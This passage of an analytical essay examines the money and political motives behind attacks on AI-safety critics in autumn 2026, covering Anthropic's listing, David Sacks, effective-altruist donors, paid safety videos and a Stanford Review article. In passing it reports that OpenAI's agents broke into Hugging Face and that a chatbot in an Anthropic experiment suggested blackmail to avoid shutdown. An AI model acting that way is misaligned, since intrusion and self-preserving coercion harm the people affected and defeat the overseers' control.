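A better study would select accounts based on their activity before the news broke. Researchers could take 200 people who wrote about AI in August, half of whom had money in the industry, match the two groups for knowledge and audience size, and count how often each group attacked Coxon in September. They could also look for several accounts using the same unusual phrase or making the same factual mistake within minutes of each other, which would be much harder to explain as coincidence. Evidence of payment or shared instructions would be stronger still, as it was in the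 Syngenta case.

### An industry on both sides

The heads of several leading laboratories agreed with much of what Coxon wanted. Within days of his resignation, Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk made similar calls. Huang called the safety fears "made up" and saw no need to slow down, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*. He and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were trying to build a more positive message about AI.

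This split is roughly what one would expect from the companies' finances. If every developer delays training its next model by a year, none falls behind the others and all save money in the meantime, while a firm that sells them chips loses a year of orders. Nvidia owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but slower development would hurt its main business first. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia had recently bought Hugging Face for $13 billion, which gave it a further interest in rules that don't restrict open models.

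Financial interests don't explain everyone's position, and Musk's stake in xAI would not have predicted all of his. He called the reaction to Coxon's thread a psy op, then endorsed slowing down a few days later. Hindustan Times reported that he also joined Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in speaking to Trump against a plan for an industry-funded regulator, and that they stalled it. These positions are not quite contradictory, since someone can fear AI and still distrust a regulator that his competitors help to fund.

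OpenAI was also divided. Altman endorsed a slower pace, but Johnston found that Leading the Future, which Brockman had helped to fund, was among the groups attacking people who wanted to slow down. By then, Brockman had said he had no plans to give more.

The conversation about the regulator may have mattered more than all the posts. Three executives spoke to the one person who could approve the plan, and it stalled. They apparently did not need to damage anyone's reputation. This fits the argument that a company with a lot at stake will use the easiest method of influence, and that smearing critics is seldom the easiest method for a chief executive who can phone the president.

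The attackers' favourite target was Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which was preparing for a record share sale. Curi and Caputo noted that the attacks worried the company's investors. The reaction therefore put part of the prize at risk, although Anthropic's competitors might have gained from it.

### Money and other motives

Many of the people who attacked AI's critics had several reasons to do so. Sacks is a Republican adviser and thinks strict rules would help China. His venture firm also owns stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups, and some White House officials privately researched whether he could profit from blocking regulation. Their research shows that his colleagues were suspicious, but it doesn't show that he acted for money. He might well go on saying the same things if he lost all his investments.

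Party politics was at least as important in the White House. Most of the members of Congress who responded to Coxon were Democrats, and in a 2024 survey 70 per cent of effective altruists placed themselves on the left. Officials thought Anthropic employed too many liberals and former Biden staff. One senior official said the White House had advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Party politics alone could explain why these officials would attack Coxon before an election. Forlini adds that the administration feared a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted, which is both a political and a financial reason.

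The argument about China had American and Chinese supporters. Trump said that a slowdown would serve China's interests, while the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it a way to "contain" China. They may have been referring to different proposals. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese ones could catch up, whereas a worldwide slowdown would preserve America's lead. People with no financial stake in AI can sincerely hold either worry.

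Supporters of open models worried that only today's leading laboratories could afford to comply with new rules. Tom's Hardware found that only three of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, came from Western companies. The other seven were Chinese open models, most of them cheaper than the leading Western ones. Restrictions on such models could therefore be worth a lot to OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware presented this as speculation, but it is a reasonable ground for suspicion when the two companies ask for regulation.

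Some people didn't believe the warnings, or disliked how they had spread. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, at first took Coxon's story largely at face value. After his son looked into Coxon's background, Goertzel concluded that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement before he joined either company, and that its members had used well-practised methods to promote his thread. Yet in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel also wrote that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. His account shows that a person can come to attack a critic through his own reading, without joining a campaign.

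The most informative cases are those that help separate financial motives from partisan ones. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and "dangerous". The donor had a financial reason to say so but not a partisan one. Stewartson had no known reason of either kind. On the other side, Wiles and Bessent wanted more safeguards even though they worked for Trump. These few examples can't show how common each motive was, but they rule out the idea that everyone who attacked the critics did it for money, or for the Republican Party.

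### What the polls showed

Most Americans were still worried about AI that autumn, despite the attacks. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In a survey by the Democratic pollster David Shor, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80 per cent expected it to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reproduces Shor's results along with a national poll in which nearly eight in ten people favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

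Shor also tested the administration's argument about the risk from China. Large majorities in both parties still supported immediate government action on AI after hearing it.

Many voters were concerned about AI, but it was not yet a high priority for them. Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, but it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Respondents can also agree that AI "could" threaten humanity while thinking it unlikely.

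Forlini wrote that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign, but this does not show that the attacks on critics backfired. News of the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's thread and warnings from the heads of the laboratories reached the public at about the same time, and any of them could have raised concern. Concern might have risen further without the attacks on critics.

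The polls also didn't measure whether the critics had been discredited, since someone can think AI is dangerous and still come to regard effective altruists as a cult. To find that out, a pollster would have to ask how much people trust METR, Coxon or Anthropic, preferably before and after they read something like the White House memo.

### What happened to the critics

METR kept its access to lawmakers. Its president, Chris Painter, testified at the Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn. The committee included Josh Hawley, a very conservative Republican from Missouri. One observer sympathetic to the witnesses reported that every senator who took part wanted both new laws and stricter liability for developers. Politicians who attend a hearing on rogue AI are more likely than others to be worried about it, so their views are weak evidence of what the rest of Congress thinks. Still, the hearing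 suggests that the attacks had not made METR too controversial for Republicans to listen to.

The treatment of Coxon did not deter everyone from resigning in public, though people whom it did deter would not have announced it. Robert O'Callahan, for example, left Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and wrote that AI was "already progressing too fast".

Effective altruists said their movement was growing. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that "people are curious to learn about us now", and pointed to attendance at a mid-October conference in New York. His role gives him a reason to sound optimistic, and conference attendees are the people least put off by the attacks. He also admitted that some of the movement's ideas were strange enough for people to misunderstand, and said it needed to explain itself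 better.

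## The charge that the critics are the ones with money at stake

Many people who attacked AI's critics in September 2026 said the critics were the ones with something to gain. The charge had some factual basis, since Anthropic both warns about AI and sells it, donors who fund safety research were among Anthropic's first investors, and safety groups pay people to make videos. Critics might therefore exaggerate the danger to advertise a product, win rules that keep competitors out, or please their donors.

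### Warnings as advertising

A company that warns its software could one day overpower humanity also implies that the software is very good. Scott Alexander, who rejects this explanation for the warnings, fairly summarizes it on his blog Astral Codex Ten as the idea that AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to help run a business. The warnings also make the company look responsible. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned of catastrophic risks and suggested that it was best placed to deal with them, Hindustan Times reported. Researchers who think AI is both momentous and dangerous may prefer to work for such a company, so the warnings could help with recruitment even if customers ignore them.

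Critics on the left make a related charge about public money. In 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that there was only a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks carried out by AI. They asked governments to pay for cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. JB Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen replied that a threat serious enough for urgent public action also justified binding rules on the companies that created it, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. His complaint holds even if the warning is accurate, because the same companies could sell the defences.

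For years, the heads of the largest technology companies mostly played down the dangers of AI. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2023 Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. If talking about the dangers helped sell software, they would presumably have done so.

Anthropic's prospectus is a better test of whether the company uses extinction as a sales pitch, because the company wrote it to impress investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He is worried about AI himself and may want more alarm than a neutral reader would. But if Anthropic were using the risk to attract investors, it would probably have given it more space.

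Anthropic also told investors that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A delay costs money when customers want more than a company can supply, so this is some evidence that Anthropic's caution isn't only talk. It would be stronger if someone outside Anthropic had reported how long the delay lasted and what it cost. Advertising is probably a welcome side effect of Anthropic's warnings and a poor explanation for why so many people outside the company give them too.

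### Rules that keep rivals out

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems that companies like his were building. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

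Dario Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies. Anthropic has said that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

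Sacks was right that the incentive exists. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. A rule that cost the company $50 million a year to follow, but stopped a new rival from taking 1 per cent of its sales, would protect $680 million of annual revenue, nearly fourteen times the cost of following it.

But a rule can only shut out small rivals if they have to follow it. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it raises Anthropic's costs but hardly raises a start-up's. A company that wanted to shut out newcomers would ask for something like a fixed licence fee for everyone. Support for restrictions on open models would be much better evidence for Sacks's charge, because those restrictions would cost Anthropic little.

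Anthropic's record on regulation looks fairly ordinary for a company with a lot to lose. In 2024 it asked California for changes to SB 1047 that would have reduced its own exposure. It has since funded a political network that favours stricter rules. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A sincere company might take this position because it fears that pausing alone would give the lead to someone less careful, but an insincere one would also want its rivals restricted. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, the development that Jacob Coxon said frightened him most.

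None of this makes Anthropic's proposals bad. Lawmakers should read them as they would Meta's or Andreessen Horowitz's, asking who would pay under each clause and who would be exempt.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

A month after accusing Anthropic, Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a campaign of fear that he said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires in effective altruism had paid for (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She traced more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk from AI to a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that month.

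Open Philanthropy said it supported nonpartisan work on managing the risks of AI, which it called unprecedented, and that the technology also had enormous potential. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map used similar language but were far more fragmented than Sacks thought.

The $1 billion paid for much besides publicity, including efforts to study and reduce the risk, and Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of a few donors. Testing his theory would require comparing the United States with similar countries where these donors spend little.

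The donors also seem to have spent their money promoting the wrong fear. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships.

A more modest version of Sacks's argument is harder to answer. Over the past decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take AI risk seriously, and the people they trained found jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Without that money, there would be fewer experts on AI risk. The same is true of most subjects that philanthropists support, including malaria, but malaria researchers can check their claims against case counts. Researchers who study the risk of human extinction from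 AI have no comparable data, so their mistakes are harder to correct. They would also lose their case for further grants if they concluded that the risk was negligible.

### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Moskovitz and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 and own no stake in the company. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* put that stake at an estimated $500 million in November 2025. The couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year to direct any large return to philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

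After the move, they should not get richer from the stake, which answers the crudest form of the charge, but their philanthropy still gains when Anthropic does. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives Anthropic's valuation in February 2026 as $380 billion, about a quarter of its value at the listing. A holding worth $500 million then or earlier would now be worth roughly $2 billion, minus any dilution from new shares. Jaan Tallinn, another leading donor to AI safety, made his money at Skype and was an early investor in Anthropic. He did not answer The Philadelphia Inquirer's questions, and Coefficient Giving declined to comment.

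Coefficient Giving's spending on AI is growing. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of the two nonprofits that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Mizell (2026), in the Fox News article *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI. For comparison, Moskovitz and Tuna have given away more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in the 2025 financial year, and the largest share has gone to global health.

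Much bigger sums may come from Anthropic itself. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that each founder holds about 240 million shares. Each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders say they will give away 80 per cent, a combined $112 billion according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. Each would keep about $4 billion. The pledges are not binding, and each founder planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* noted.

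Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety groups. Some probably will, since nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving and whose job is to attract donors with AI wealth, expects that wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, twice the total that Weiss-Blatt counted.

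This money may not encourage people to exaggerate the danger. If a slowdown halved Anthropic's share price, the founders' pledge would shrink from $112 billion to $56 billion. A nonprofit that hopes for a share of it therefore has a reason to support rules that Anthropic would accept and to limit its criticism of the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was "a real risk" of many people in AI safety being "too cozy with AI companies". Campaigners who merely follow others worry about this risk less than they should, and Sacks's theory of a fear campaign doesn't account for it.

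The Hugging Face investigation shows how complicated these interests can be. Redwood's main funder gains if Anthropic prospers, and the report embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rival. But OpenAI itself brought Redwood in, and presumably knew who funded it.

The press has similar ties. Transformer, the newsletter that broke much of the news about Leading the Future, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Its reporting may be entirely accurate, but this funding is relevant to how far readers should trust its unnamed sources.

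### Paid videos from safety groups

The videos that ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, put on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. That would pay for 20 videos a month at $5,000 each, the rate an agency offered for videos carrying Build American AI's message about China.

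Another programme, the Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, including one who had previously made videos about novels. In return, 60 per cent of their output had to be about AI's effects on society.

The Philadelphia Inquirer found the groups willing to talk about this, and the institute publishes its budget. Hank Green, who made the paid SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, so the money evidently did not buy his agreement. But being open with a reporter is not the same as being open with viewers, who need to see in a Frame fellow's video itself that a sponsor required most of her output to be about AI.

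Exaggeration also attracts audiences, regardless of who funds it. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views.

### The Stanford Review's account of a campaign

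The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the fullest case that there was a coordinated effort. It claimed that effective altruists had planned to win public support for a slowdown and had used the Hugging Face attack, the *Pacing the Frontier* statement and Coxon's resignation to do it. Many of the article's facts are on the public record, but they support much less than it concludes.

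| Link | What the article documents | What it infers |
|---|---|---|
| Two members of Congress introduced AI bills two days after the attack became public | Anthropic ranked first and second among their campaign contributors | The bills were part of the effort |
| Guidelight AI Standards and Encode helped with *Pacing the Frontier* | The organisers acknowledged the help | Effective altruists were behind the statement |
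| METR and Redwood investigated the attack | Staff had worked for effective altruist groups, and the donors overlap | The report prepared the ground for a slowdown |
| Coxon announced his resignation | The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes earlier | The whole sequence was premeditated |

The best evidence concerns Coxon. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Kokotajlo and Encode's Nathan Calvin both reposted his thread within 15 minutes. They may have found it through the newspaper, but more likely somebody told them to expect it. Coxon had clearly arranged some publicity in advance, as people with an announcement often do, and this has no bearing on whether his fears were justified.

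The evidence for a plan going back to July is weak. Anyone who planned the whole sequence would have had to know that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face. Far more plausibly, campaigners already wanted a slowdown and used an event that helped their case. The donations are weak evidence too. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so rankings of corporate donors normally add up gifts from employees and company political committees. One of the two bills was also an amended version of an existing bill.

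Most of the other links in the article are personal: accounts on an effective altruism forum, former jobs, a marriage, and a past relationship between Redwood's founder and Caroline Ellison, who went to prison over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. These show that many people in AI safety know each other, which is common in a small field. The article also says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark.

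It leaves out some of the most relevant connections. It omits Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments in Anthropic, although it discusses both men as donors. It describes the career of Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, without mentioning that Amodei hired him at OpenAI in 2017. Astral Codex Ten, quoting The New Yorker, recounts that Hedley then proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avert a dangerous race. Their history at OpenAI is a closer link to Amodei than a forum account, and it also suggests that both men wanted laboratories to coordinate years before doing so could have helped Anthropic.

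The same method could tie the newspaper to the AI industry. Peter Thiel co-founded The Stanford Review as a student and also co-founded Palantir, which sells AI software. Palantir's chief technology officer attacked AI safety that September. These connections would be a poor reason to dismiss the article.

### What Scott Alexander's replies establish

Alexander calls the stories about corporate plots "clearly false". He argues first that experts with no stake in the leading companies are just as worried. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research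 to have higher priority.

With 1,580 answers, chance would move the result by only two or three percentage points. Differences in who chose to answer could matter much more. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or higher were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, and they made up half the respondents, they would be only a third of all those invited. That would still be too many specialists for a few donors to have hired. The question also covers both extinction and disempowerment, so some respondents may have expected people to survive under the control of machines.

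The survey is compatible with The Philadelphia Inquirer's statement that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, because a researcher can think that disaster is possible in the long run and still see no sign that it is close.

Alexander gives no separate figure for company employees, so his evidence does not support his claim that they are as worried as people outside the companies. Grace and her colleagues could test this claim directly if they published their survey answers by employer.

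Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and now campaign on AI risk, which Hinton left Google to do. Alexander adds that Yann LeCun, who shared the award and isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. If that counts against LeCun, then Amodei's company, worth about 500 times as much, counts against Amodei.

His second argument is that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei was debating with other worried people how to handle superintelligence. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and that governments should regulate it.

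These dates make it very unlikely that the three men invented the danger to sell their products. They are weaker evidence about what the men have done since. Someone can sincerely hold a belief for ten years and gradually come to think it supports whatever rule suits his company. Altman's public statements also changed as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, so if commercial interest influenced him then, it made him more reassuring. By the autumn of 2026 he was endorsing a slower pace.

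Alexander also points to people who gave up or risked money to speak, including Kokotajlo and Coxon. They clearly did not do it to raise the value of their shares, but money isn't the only reward. Within two days of resigning, Coxon had appeared on Fox News, CBS, MSNBC and other outlets. Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit and became one of the best-known people in his field. A person who likes being admired may value that attention highly. The same is true of people who attack the critics and end up on popular podcasts or on the phone with the president.

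Finally, Alexander argues that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's experience partly supports him, since its positions on AI contributed to a dispute with the Pentagon and made it a target of the White House just before it sold its shares. But companies often misjudge how a strategy will turn out, so the trouble Anthropic's warnings caused it doesn't show what it expected when it gave them.

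### How much a motive should count

Suppose a listener thinks a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and then hears somebody warn about it. If the person warning has nothing to gain, they might give the warning 90 per cent of the time when the model is dangerous and 10 per cent of the time when it is safe. The warning is then nine times as likely if the model is dangerous, so the listener should raise the estimate from 20 to 69 per cent.

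If the speaker profits from alarm, they might also give the warning 60 per cent of the time when the model is safe. The warning is then only one and a half times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, so the estimate should rise only from 20 to 27 per cent. The motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but it doesn't push the estimate below 20 per cent, because even a biased person is a little more likely to warn about a real danger. Finding a motive therefore cannot refute a claim, and only returns the listener roughly to where they were before they heard it.

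A financial motive should lower trust in Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, since nobody can check the number. The motive matters much less for an experiment that other researchers can repeat.

People can also speak against their interest. An executive who is about to sell shares normally wants to reassure buyers, so an alarming admission from him deserves extra weight. Amodei's motives are harder to judge because alarm can improve Anthropic's reputation or bring it favourable rules, but can also hurt the company's share price and its relations with the government. It makes sense to discount what he says somewhat and to look for the same claim from people who stand neither to gain nor to lose.

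### One disclosure rule for both sides

A fair rule would require anyone who argues publicly about AI to disclose any shares in, or payments from, companies the argument could help or hurt. They would also have to name any funder that supplies more than, say, a tenth of their organisation's income, and disclose that funder's stakes in such companies. The disclosure would have to appear alongside the argument, such as in the article or video.

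Under this rule, Fei-Fei Li and Dan Hendrycks would both have disclosed their financial ties when they argued about SB 1047. Sacks would name his venture firm's AI holdings whenever he attacked "doomers". When reporting on OpenAI, Redwood would say that its own main funder benefits from a stake in Anthropic. In an essay about slowing the industry down, Amodei would state the value of his shares, even though most readers know he has some. The Frame fellows and the influencers whom Build American AI's agency recruited would have to tell viewers who was paying them and on what terms.

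The rule would leave out forum accounts, former flatmates and past relationships, which take up much of The Stanford Review's article. It would also protect small donors. With a threshold of a tenth, OpenAI would have learned whether Musk was a major backer of Encode without learning who gave $50.
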